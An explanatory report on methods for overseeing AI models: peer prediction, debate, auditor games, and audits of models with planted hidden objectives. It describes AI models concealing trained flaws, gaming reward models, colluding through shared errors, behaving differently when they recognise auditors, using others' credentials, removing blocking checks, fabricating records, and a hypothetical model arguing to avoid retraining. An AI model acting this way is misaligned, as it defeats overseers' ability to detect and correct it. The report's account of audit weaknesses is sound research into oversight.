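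Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends research on the other approach in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that some goals, such as doing the right thing for reasons other than being watched, may be easier to specify through a model's internal activity than through its behaviour. He also points out that all training optimises a proxy, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept behaviour as a proxy but forbid internal activity. He wants researchers to find out what the technique does, but doesn't claim that leading developers should use it now.

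A commenter replied that the order of the checks matters. If developers train on behaviour, they can still look at a model's reasoning or internal activity for signs that the training went wrong. If they train on internal activity and the warning signs disappear, they may have nothing left to check. The commenter also expected companies to assume that a useful technique was safe until someone proved otherwise.

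Nanda answered that there are many possible ways to check a model's internal activity, and training against one probe may leave the others intact. He also doubts that any current lie detector is reliable enough to be worth saving. He worries more when developers keep retraining a probe as the model changes, because they may end up with a model that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, they can probably train a new one afterwards. Goodfire kept its probes fixed during training, as did Cundy and Gleave.

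Other contributions also fall between the two positions. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* expects developers to train on internal activity eventually, because editing a model's goals directly is much harder. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* supports research on such training but agrees with critics who oppose applying it straightforwardly to language models. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, notes that ordinary training already includes many rough proxies for alignment, and argues that some are more useful in training and others are more useful held back from it.

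Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers train a model with one lie detector and keep a separate monitor out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector. They would use a detector in training only if it caught more than 90% of lies, preferably with a method such as DPO and a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model.

The second detector loses some of its independence each time the developer changes the training because a model failed the check. Engineers normally use such results to decide what to try next, so their later models can become fitted to the check. MacDermott acknowledges this problem, but he thinks experience with ordinary machine learning suggests that it is much smaller than the problem of training on the check directly.

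## Paying for truthful answers when nobody holds the answer key

Training a lie detector requires someone who can recognise lies, and rewarding confessions requires a judge who can check them. For some questions, a developer has neither. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules for such cases. The principal pays each person or model according to how well their report predicts, or matches, what others report about the same thing.

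The method grew out of research on product reviews. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) looked for a way to reward honest reviewers when no one will establish a product's true quality. Paying reviewers to agree with each other doesn't work. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so she earns more by hiding her bad experience.

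In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one pleases 45%. A buyer who dislikes the product should still think the next buyer has a 54% chance of liking it. If the website paid her for agreeing with the next buyer, she would claim to have liked it.

Under peer prediction, the website turns her review into a forecast of the next one. "Liked it" becomes a forecast of 71% that the next buyer will like it, and "disliked it" becomes 54%. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that her forecast gave to the next buyer's actual report. If she disliked the product, her expected scores are:

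- honest review: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 ≈ −0.69
- false review: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 ≈ −0.75

She loses fewer points by being honest, and the website can add a constant to make the payments positive. She doesn't have to calculate anything, but she has to believe the next buyer will be honest. The website has to know all the probabilities.

Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", published in 2004, removes that last requirement. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how others will answer. Respondents earn points for accurate predictions and for giving an answer that proves more common than predicted. Suppose 30% of respondents admit to cheating on their taxes, when the typical prediction was 20%. Admitting it scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41 points, and denying it scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13. The method relies on people treating their own experience as evidence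 about others, so that a tax cheat expects cheating to be more common than most people think.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, so the researchers knew that any claim to recognise them was false. The scoring rule did not use this information, yet it heavily penalised people who made such claims, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

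### Subtracting agreement by habit

A simpler rule needs no forecasts, but it needs many questions. It gives a rater one point for agreeing with another rater on the same question. It takes away a point if her answer to one question matches the other rater's answer to a different question. The subtraction cancels any agreement that comes from habit, such as always saying "yes".

Suppose two raters judge whether a chatbot's answers are accurate. The correct verdict is "yes" 80% of the time, and each rater is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on the same question when both are right or both are wrong:

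0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

Each rater says "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so their answers to different questions match with probability

0.74² + 0.26² ≈ 0.615.

Truthful raters therefore earn 0.82 − 0.615, or about 0.205 points per question. Two raters who always say "yes" earn 1 − 1 = 0. If only one does, she earns 0.74 − 0.74 = 0. At $5 a point, a truthful rater earns about $1.02 per question, enough to cover $1 of checking.

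But raters can score just as well, or better, without being truthful. If both reverse every verdict, they still score 0.205. They could score more by saying "yes" whenever the chatbot's answer has an even number of words and "no" otherwise. They would then always agree on the same question and agree about half the time on different ones, for a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Human raters would probably have to conspire to do this, but two models with similar training might share such a habit without communicating.

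### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A separate and usually smaller model, the expert, estimates how likely participant B's answer is, first without help and then after reading participant A's answer. A's score is

ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer).

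If A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, A earns about 1.1 points. If it misleads the expert and lowers the estimate to 5%, A loses about 1.4. A useless answer earns about zero. Every participant takes a turn in each role.

The researchers used experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In the main deception tests, the participants had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and some had instructions to deceive. When the expert graded each answer directly, without peer prediction, it was worse than guessing at separating honest answers from deceptive ones if the participants were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally got better as the size gap widened.

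Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because an expert that can't solve the problem itself has to rely on the answer it has just read. A helpful answer then improves its forecast a lot, and a misleading one makes it much worse.

They also used the scores in training. They first trained Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, to give deceptive answers, using 50,000 examples. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer prediction score. With scores from the 135-million-parameter expert, the model regained most of its lost accuracy. It regained less when a 7-billion-parameter judge graded the answers directly. Peer prediction training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, so this is evidence that it can repair a model trained to deceive, but not that it can make an ordinary model more truthful.

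The scores are also a poor guide to whether an individual answer is correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.24 for direct grading by a 7-billion-parameter judge. Correlations for averages over whole subjects were higher in some fields, such as mathematics (0.80), but were 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best. A developer therefore still needs some known answers, and has to assume that an expert chosen using them also works on questions nobody can answer.

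One theorem shows that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays more on average. A second theorem allows for different beliefs if there are enough participants and experts. Suppose a question has four possible answers, both of the theorem's limits on how much beliefs vary equal 1, and the developer wants 95% confidence that lying gains at most 0.1 points. Then about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts are enough. For free-form answers of up to 1,024 characters, the same formula gives more than a million of each. Smaller groups might also work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the evidence for its success comes only from the experiment itself.

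### When models agree and are wrong

All these rules assume that raters' errors are mostly independent. If models learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes. The table returns to the rule that subtracts agreement on different questions. Both models are still right 90% of the time, and only the overlap between their errors changes:

| Questions both models get wrong | Agreement on the same question | Average pay | Chance they are wrong when they agree |
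|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 0.205 | 1.2% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.285 | 5.6% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 100% | 0.385 | 10% |

The models are no more accurate in the last row than in the first, but they earn almost twice as much. The rule can even punish accuracy. When paired with one of these models, a model that was always right would earn about 0.256, while one that made all the same mistakes as its partner would earn 0.385. Training on this reward would push a model towards any mistakes it could predict its peers would make.

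Qiu and colleagues tested a version of this problem with four participants. When one lied, it scored worse than the honest ones. When two or three lied, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored the liars higher. A 360-million-parameter expert still favoured honesty when two lied, but gave mixed results when three did. Qiu's team also tried participants from different model families and a model that Wen and colleagues had trained on human approval, and small experts still did well. But in those tests, some models lied while others didn't. If every participant shared a false belief, it would look like honest agreement.

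A developer can estimate how often the models agree on a wrong answer by having experts check a random sample of the answers they agree on. In the table's example, 100 checks would find about one error if the models' mistakes were independent and about ten if they were identical. This works only for questions that experts can answer. AISI lists how to define "independence" as an open problem for safety methods that rely on independent models. Using models from different companies may help, but their training data probably overlaps.

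### Debate

In debate, two models defend different answers in front of a weaker judge, which may be a person or another model, and the one that persuades the judge earns the reward. This is meant to help the judge settle a dispute it couldn't resolve alone, because each debater has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

Suppose one debater presents a calculation with 1,000 steps, one of them wrong. Its opponent says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, only one step is in dispute, and the judge only has to check that one.

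This fails if the opponent can't find the error. It may know that the conclusion is false without being able to say which step is wrong, especially if the other debater has made the argument needlessly complicated. A judge who checked ten of the 1,000 steps at random would have only a 1% chance of finding the error. The judge could reject any argument too long to check, but that would exclude sound arguments too.

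Khan, Hughes and colleagues, cited by Qiu and colleagues, reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, a model that learned to argue without an opponent became better at winning approval for wrong answers, although flaws in that study's training make the comparison uncertain. Persuasiveness may help the judge only when the model faces an opponent. Two copies of the same model might be poor opponents, because neither would notice a mistake that both make.

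It remains unclear when debate can be relied on. AISI asks under what assumptions debate fails when the models have aims of their own. For example, if a model knows that the result will be used to retrain it, it might argue in whatever way is least likely to change it, even if that means losing.

### Solvers and auditors

Debate takes a lot of resources, so a developer might use it only for answers that look suspicious. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose training a second model, the auditor, to decide which of the first model's answers to send for a fuller examination, such as a debate. The first model, the solver, gains something from a persuasive wrong answer but loses reward if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns a reward for each bad answer it catches, loses some reward for each audit, and loses an additional amount for each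 false alarm.

If the solver and the auditor each respond to the other's behaviour, the game has an equilibrium in which

- share of good answers = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)
- share of answers audited = solver's gain from a bad answer / reward it loses when caught

Suppose the auditor gains 5 for catching a bad answer, loses 1 for each audit and loses another 3 for a false alarm. The solver gains 1 from a bad answer and loses 4 if caught. Half the answers are then good, and the auditor checks a quarter of them. If the developer doubles the solver's loss to 8, half the answers are still bad, because auditing becomes less worthwhile and the auditor checks only an eighth of them. A larger penalty would deter cheating if a regulator fixed the audit rate in advance. To get better answers here, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. Raising the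 reward for a catch from 5 to 15 would increase the share of good answers to 78%.

Training won't necessarily settle at this equilibrium. As the solver improves, the auditor has less reason to check, and the solver can then profit from bad answers again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. After each round, a program chooses one of eight reward schemes, favouring those that have recently produced good results on separate problems.

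They tested this on programming tasks with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write one test that it expected the program to fail. The share of problems for which the solver submitted an incorrect program fell from 62% to 29%. With fixed rewards, or with no auditor in training, that share stayed at about 60%. On a different benchmark, the solver submitted incorrect programs for 57% of problems, compared with 84% for a model trained with a simple fixed reward.

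Part of that improvement came from the solver declining to answer. On the second benchmark, it solved fewer problems than the model with the fixed reward. It also scored below the original, untrained model on the researchers' measure of overall value, which gives only a little credit for declining. They ran each version once, so chance may explain some of the differences. More importantly, they based the training rewards on reliable tests of whether each program was correct. The experiment shows that changing rewards can help when an answer key exists, but nobody has yet shown that the method works when a fallible debate replaces the key.

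### Will a model pay for the check?

An auditor model may have to do demanding work that mainly benefits others. Economists call the temptation to skip such work when no one can observe it "moral hazard". Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that the same problem arises when one AI model delegates work to others. The supervising model receives the others' reports but often lacks access to the material they read or the reasoning behind their reports.

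Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether models respond to this temptation as economic theory predicts. In one experiment, a model could answer an easy question and earn 0.35 points. Or it could give up those points and pay a fee, k, to reveal a hidden hazard in its partner's task. Revealing the hazard earned the team one point in total, of which the model received a stated share. A model that cared only about its own score would reveal the hazard when

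its share > 0.35 + k.

With a fee of 0.10, the threshold is 45%. The team as a whole gains from the check at any fee below 0.65, so a selfish model will often skip a check that is worth making.

Three of the five models switched close to the predicted threshold across nine different fees. The table shows how often they paid for the check when doing so would leave them 0.05 points worse off, no better or worse off, or 0.05 points better off:

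| Model | Worse off | No difference | Better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

The other two, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, paid for the check more than half the time at every share and fee. Fable paid in 98% of the cases where doing so would lose it points, even though it could correctly identify which choice would earn more. Opus paid in 46% of such cases, so it must have paid for the check more often, on average, when the loss was large than when it was only 0.05 points. In some of their explanations, Fable and Opus put their partner's safety ahead of their own score.

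That generosity did not carry over to the full game, where the partner was another model instead of a script. With a fee of 0.10, Fable paid for the check only 27% of the time and its team never succeeded, while Sol always paid and its team always succeeded. So a developer can't assume that a model that checks conscientiously in one setting will do so in another. Both experiments also stated the payoffs in the instructions, so they show how models respond to incentives they read about. Training models on those incentives may affect them differently.

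Malenfant next tried rewarding results by having a program repeatedly rewrite the models' instructions to raise their scores in the game. Muse's team success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but its checking rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the training cases, the hazardous option always had the highest advertised value, so Muse could avoid it without paying to check. When Malenfant made the hazard unrelated to advertised value, success with the rewritten instructions fell to 12.5%. When the hazardous option always had the lowest advertised value, success fell to zero. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89% and 100% of the time in those two versions.

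An alternative method, CREDIT, trains on sets of cases that look identical but have different hazards, so a model can't succeed in all of them without checking. It rewards a check only if the improvement in the result outweighs the effort of checking in every case in the set. Models given instructions written with this method kept checking when the pattern of hazards changed. However, a developer has to know where the hazards are to build the sets, so CREDIT can train a model only on cases where someone already has the answer.

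## Planting known flaws to measure the auditors

Researchers can test auditors by training a model to have a particular flaw, giving it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is, and counting how often they find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can tell when the auditors miss it. Nobody can say how many hidden flaws an auditor has missed in an ordinary model.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published by Anthropic in March 2025, describes such a game. Researchers taught a model about errors that reward models supposedly make and trained it to exploit some of them. The model then began to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, including things that no one had rewarded. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the aim or the training, and three of them found the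 aim. Those three had access to the model's internal activity and training data, and they used both, along with prompts designed to make the model reveal itself. The fourth team could only converse with the model.

The result suggests that access matters, but the teams also had different members, and four teams are too few to establish a success rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a later game, auditors who could only send requests and read the answers failed to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

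Games with human auditors are also hard to repeat, because the players know the answer afterward. Researchers therefore reran the March 2025 game with AI agents as the auditors, which start each attempt with no memory of previous ones.

### Fifty-six flawed models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 flawed models to test automated auditors. They chose 14 flaws, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each flaw, they trained one version of Llama 3.3 on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the flaw, and another on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained two copies of each version not to confess. The milder method showed the model only answers that kept the flaw secret, while the stronger one also penalised answers that revealed it.

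The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a flawed model until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then named ten possible flaws. It succeeded if any of the ten matched the real one, in the judgement of another model. It made 16 attempts on each flawed model with each set of tools:

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
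| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The helper was another model that wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them all. Without the helper, the last three tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor often didn't use them. In two thirds of the attempts where the auditor could have the audited model continue plain text, it never did.

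Having the model write the user's messages works because a model may hide a flaw when it speaks as the assistant but reveal it when it imitates the user. One planted flaw was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the auditor had the model invent users, many of them claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the model treated staff from different laboratories and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 attempts on models with the milder concealment training, but it rarely found it with chat alone.

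How the models were trained affected the results at least as much as the tools did. The average success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned their flaw from documents and received the milder concealment training, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points on the second group.

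Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger concealment training. This seems to conflict with the March 2025 game, where only the teams with deeper access succeeded. The results may differ because those teams could also search the training data, while the automated auditor could not.

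Sometimes the auditor had the evidence and misread it. One model's flaw was to write programs that just returned the answers the tests expected. A tool showed that the model was responding to the input and output formats of programming contests, which strongly hinted at this flaw, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Human investigators have seen the same weakness in AI agents in a real case. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reports.

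### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that 20 in 100 models have a hidden flaw and that an audit finds 80% of such flaws. The audit catches 16 of the flawed models and clears the other 4, along with the 80 sound ones. A model with a clean report then has a 4 in 84 chance of a hidden flaw, or about 5%. In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before the audit and d is the detection rate, the chance after a clean report is

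p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

If the audit finds 80% of planted flaws but only 40% of those that arise naturally, the chance is 12 in 92, or about 13%. The same formula gives a rough value for the success rates in *AuditBench*, again starting from 20%:

| Detection rate | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 22% (average tool, hardest models) | 16% |
| 58% (best tool, all models) | 10% |
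| 87% (best tool, easiest models) | 3% |

These values are probably too favourable. The automated auditor was told that every model had a flaw and could make ten guesses without penalty, whereas a real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to report.

The calculation also ignores false alarms. If the audit wrongly flags 10% of sound models, a clean report is still almost as informative, because the chance that a model with a clean report is flawed only rises from 4.8% to 5.3%. But 8 of the 24 models it flags are sound. At a detection rate of 40%, half of the flagged models are sound. *AuditBench* can't supply a false-alarm rate, because all its models have planted flaws. An auditor can avoid many false alarms by demonstrating the suspected behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues consider much easier than thinking of it in the first place.

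If a second audit's misses were independent of the first's, a second clean report would lower the chance of a flaw from 5% to 1%. But if an audit finds 80% of flaws because it always finds four kinds and never finds a fifth, repeating it adds nothing. The automated auditor's success varied with both the flaw and the tool. With chat alone, it found excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts and deference to mistaken users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found the first in 37 and the second in 41. Two different audits are therefore likely to find more flaws than the same audit run twice.

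The detection rate is uncertain when the test is small. An auditor who finds eight of ten planted flaws could have a true detection rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, at 95% confidence. After a clean report from that auditor, the chance that a flaw is present could range from less than 1% to 12%. If the auditor had found 80 of 100 planted flaws, that range would be 3% to 7%.

### Are planted flaws easier to find?

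This method assumes that auditors find real flaws about as often as planted ones, which may not be true. Planting a flaw takes a short period of extra training, which changes a small part of the network that is fairly easy to interpret, while a flaw that develops over months of ordinary training may be more spread out. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this. An auditor can also guess a planted flaw because it fits into one sentence, whereas a natural flaw might be a loose mixture of habits that has no name.

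One reply is to make planted flaws harder to find, as the concealment training did. This helps screen out tools that work only on easy targets, but it doesn't show how hard real flaws are to find. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which of their training methods best matches future models, and they recommend testing tools on many kinds of models.

Researchers can also let the flaw develop under conditions closer to ordinary training, as Anthropic did with its misaligned reward seeker. This makes auditors harder to score, because the researchers may not know exactly what the model has learned and so can't be sure whether an auditor's description is right or complete.

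Tests with planted flaws could also underestimate auditors. Most developers don't train their models to deny specific faults, so some natural flaws may be easier to find than the planted ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that alter tasks and environments to provoke misbehaviour in the company's own models. The agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Because these flaws weren't planted, OpenAI doesn't know how many the agents missed and can't calculate a detection rate.

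Two auditors who search the same model separately can produce a rough estimate of their detection rates. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first auditor found 10 of the second's 15, so its estimated detection rate is about 67%. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimated detection rate will be too high if both auditors tend to miss the same flaws.

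A model might also behave differently because it recognises the auditor. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the AI lab Transluce gave leading models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The average effect was small, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones do not. A planted flaw can imitate this kind of behaviour, as the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers did, but only if someone has already thought of it.

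If planted flaws are easier to find than real ones, the detection rate is still useful as an upper limit on the share of real flaws an auditor would find. If an auditor finds 40% of planted flaws, a clean report can lower a 20% chance of a real flaw to about 13% at best.

### METR's proposal for unreleased models

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a proposal for assessing models' alignment before release. Mother Jones describes its purpose as understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. METR asks that outside researchers be able to run their own experiments, ideally with the same access to code and computing infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools.

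With this access, an outside team could plant flaws in the developer's newest model instead of in Llama, using the developer's own training methods. Suppose it planted 50 flaws and its auditors found 45, and an equally thorough search of the model intended for release found nothing. The team could then conclude that the release model was unlikely to have flaws of those kinds, but not that it had no hidden aims. Judging the worst plausible outcome also requires evidence about what the model could do with an aim that the audit missed, and whether the company's monitoring would stop it.

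A team that sees only documents can support much weaker conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only that report, so they could assess its reasoning but not test the model. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers access close to that of its own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI has also agreed to an assessment by METR, but says the assessment's scope will be narrower than the proposal's.

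Vague claims are another obstacle. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Apollo's assessment of OpenAI is more specific. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will examine:

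- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Planted flaws could help with the second and fourth claims. If Apollo's tests failed to elicit subversion from a model trained to subvert its developer, finding none in the real model would be weak evidence that it has no such tendency.

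A detection rate could also help readers who can't see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the pace of research and not alignment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. If a company removed such evidence from an alignment audit, the auditor could still publish how often it finds planted flaws, provided that number revealed nothing confidential about the company.

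### Paying auditors by their detection rate

A regulator could send auditors a mix of real models and models with planted flaws, and pay a bonus for each planted flaw they find. Back-checks compare one auditor's work with another's, but here the regulator already knows which planted flaws the auditor should find.

Suppose a thorough audit finds 80% of flaws and a cursory one finds 30%, and the thorough one costs the auditor $150,000 more. If one model in ten has a planted flaw, and the auditor earns a bonus for finding it, a thorough audit raises the expected number of bonuses by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The bonus must exceed $150,000 ÷ 0.05 = $3 million to make the thorough audit worthwhile. If half the models had planted flaws, the threshold would fall to $600,000, but the regulator would have to build many more flawed models.

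The auditor must also be unable to tell which models have planted flaws. Otherwise it could work hard on those models and hurry through the rest. Its measured detection rate would stay at 80% while it found only 30% of real flaws, and a clean report that seemed to leave a 5% chance of a flaw would actually leave a 15% chance. This is the same problem as evaluation awareness, except that the auditor, rather than the model, recognizes the test.

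A bonus with no penalty for wrong answers would encourage auditors to list every common flaw. If the penalty for a wrong accusation equals the bonus for a correct one, an auditor will report a flaw only when it is more than 50% sure, so it won't report a 30% suspicion of something catastrophic. The regulator could instead ask for probabilities and score them with a logarithmic rule like the one for product reviews. An auditor earns the highest expected reward under this rule by reporting the probability it actually believes.

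To license auditors, the regulator has to choose a pass mark. If the test has 20 models with planted flaws and the pass mark is 16, an auditor whose true detection rate is 80% passes only 63% of the time, and one whose true rate is 60% passes 5% of the time. Lowering the mark to 14 raises those figures to 91% and 25%. With 100 models and a mark of 70, the better auditor almost always passes and the worse one passes less than 3% of the time. Auditors could practise on public models like those in *AuditBench*, so the regulator would need secret ones and would have to replace them as auditors learned the answers.

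Whichever reward the regulator chose, auditors would concentrate on the kinds of flaw the regulator knew how to plant. If it planted them all with invented documents, an auditor could do very well by having models continue plain text. In *AuditBench*, this method found over 80% of such flaws but was of little use on the hardest models. The auditor would have less reason to study the company's safeguards, judge how much harm a flaw could do, or look for kinds of misbehaviour that no one had described yet.

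Some of the neglected work could be very important, such as finding ways to oversee the aims of agents that work together. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and after investigating it, Greenblatt conceded that there were no good approaches to this problem. An auditor who earns bonuses for finding flaws in single models would lose money by trying to develop one. A licence would discourage such work less than a bonus would, because an auditor who can comfortably pass the licensing test gains nothing from further practice and can spend the time on other work, if someone pays for it.

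## Safety benchmarks and public scorecards

A published safety score can reward a developer even though no contract pays for it. A good score can attract customers and staff, and it may lead investors to expect fewer lawsuits and regulators to inspect the company less often. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) to create this kind of reputational pressure.

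Few people who respond to a score can check what it measures. Rankings also make small differences matter to developers, because a few points may be enough to pass a rival.

### When a safety score tracks capability

A developer can raise some safety scores just by building a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this was. Their title is a name for presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. They worked in three steps:

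1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best captured how the models differed. It accounted for about 71% of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order.

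They called a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. In these results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
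| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" (2024) found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated strongly with models' general capabilities. This tended to be true of tests of what a model knows about ethics, but not of tests of how it behaves. More capable models scored worse on tests of sycophancy and weapons knowledge.

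A benchmark's formula can matter as much as its subject. Suppose one model reports 60% confidence in each answer and is right 60% of the time, while another reports 90% and is right 90% of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy perfectly. But the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, gives the first 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, where lower is better. The second model scores better only because it is more accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and performance on the Brier score, but only a 20.1% correlation between accuracy and performance on a measure that isolates the error in confidence.

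A safety benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful, because a customer who wants fewer false claims benefits whether the improvement came from safety work or from a larger model. But a higher score is poor evidence that the developer did any safety work. For example, if scores usually rise 4 points with each step up in capability, and a new model is two steps more capable than the last, we would expect 8 points of a 10-point rise from capability alone, and only the other 2 need another explanation.

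A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since random scores would also have one. With only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% could reflect a true one anywhere from about zero to 70%, so it's unclear which of the two groups some benchmarks belong in.

The results also cover only models from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues note that some tests of resistance to misleading inputs may once have measured something other than capability but had become hard to tell apart from capability tests. They recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. Later studies have focused on other problems, including which risks the benchmarks leave out and how developers choose which scores to publish.

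### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking based on users' votes between the answers of two anonymous models. It measures approval rather than safety, but developers could select their best safety scores just as they can select their best Arena scores.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

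To see why this raises scores, suppose a developer submits identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. Chance moves each measured score up or down, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average top score is then:

| Copies tested | Average top score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 1,222 |

After 27 tests, the developer can publish a score of about 1,220 for a model that is no better than before.

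Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Cohere competes on the ranking, so the researchers had a stake in the dispute, which they disclosed.

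The company that runs the ranking, then called LMArena and now Arena, disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 5 points in the example above. LMArena also objected that the larger gain in the researchers' simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much scores vary. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent about the gain, giving about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

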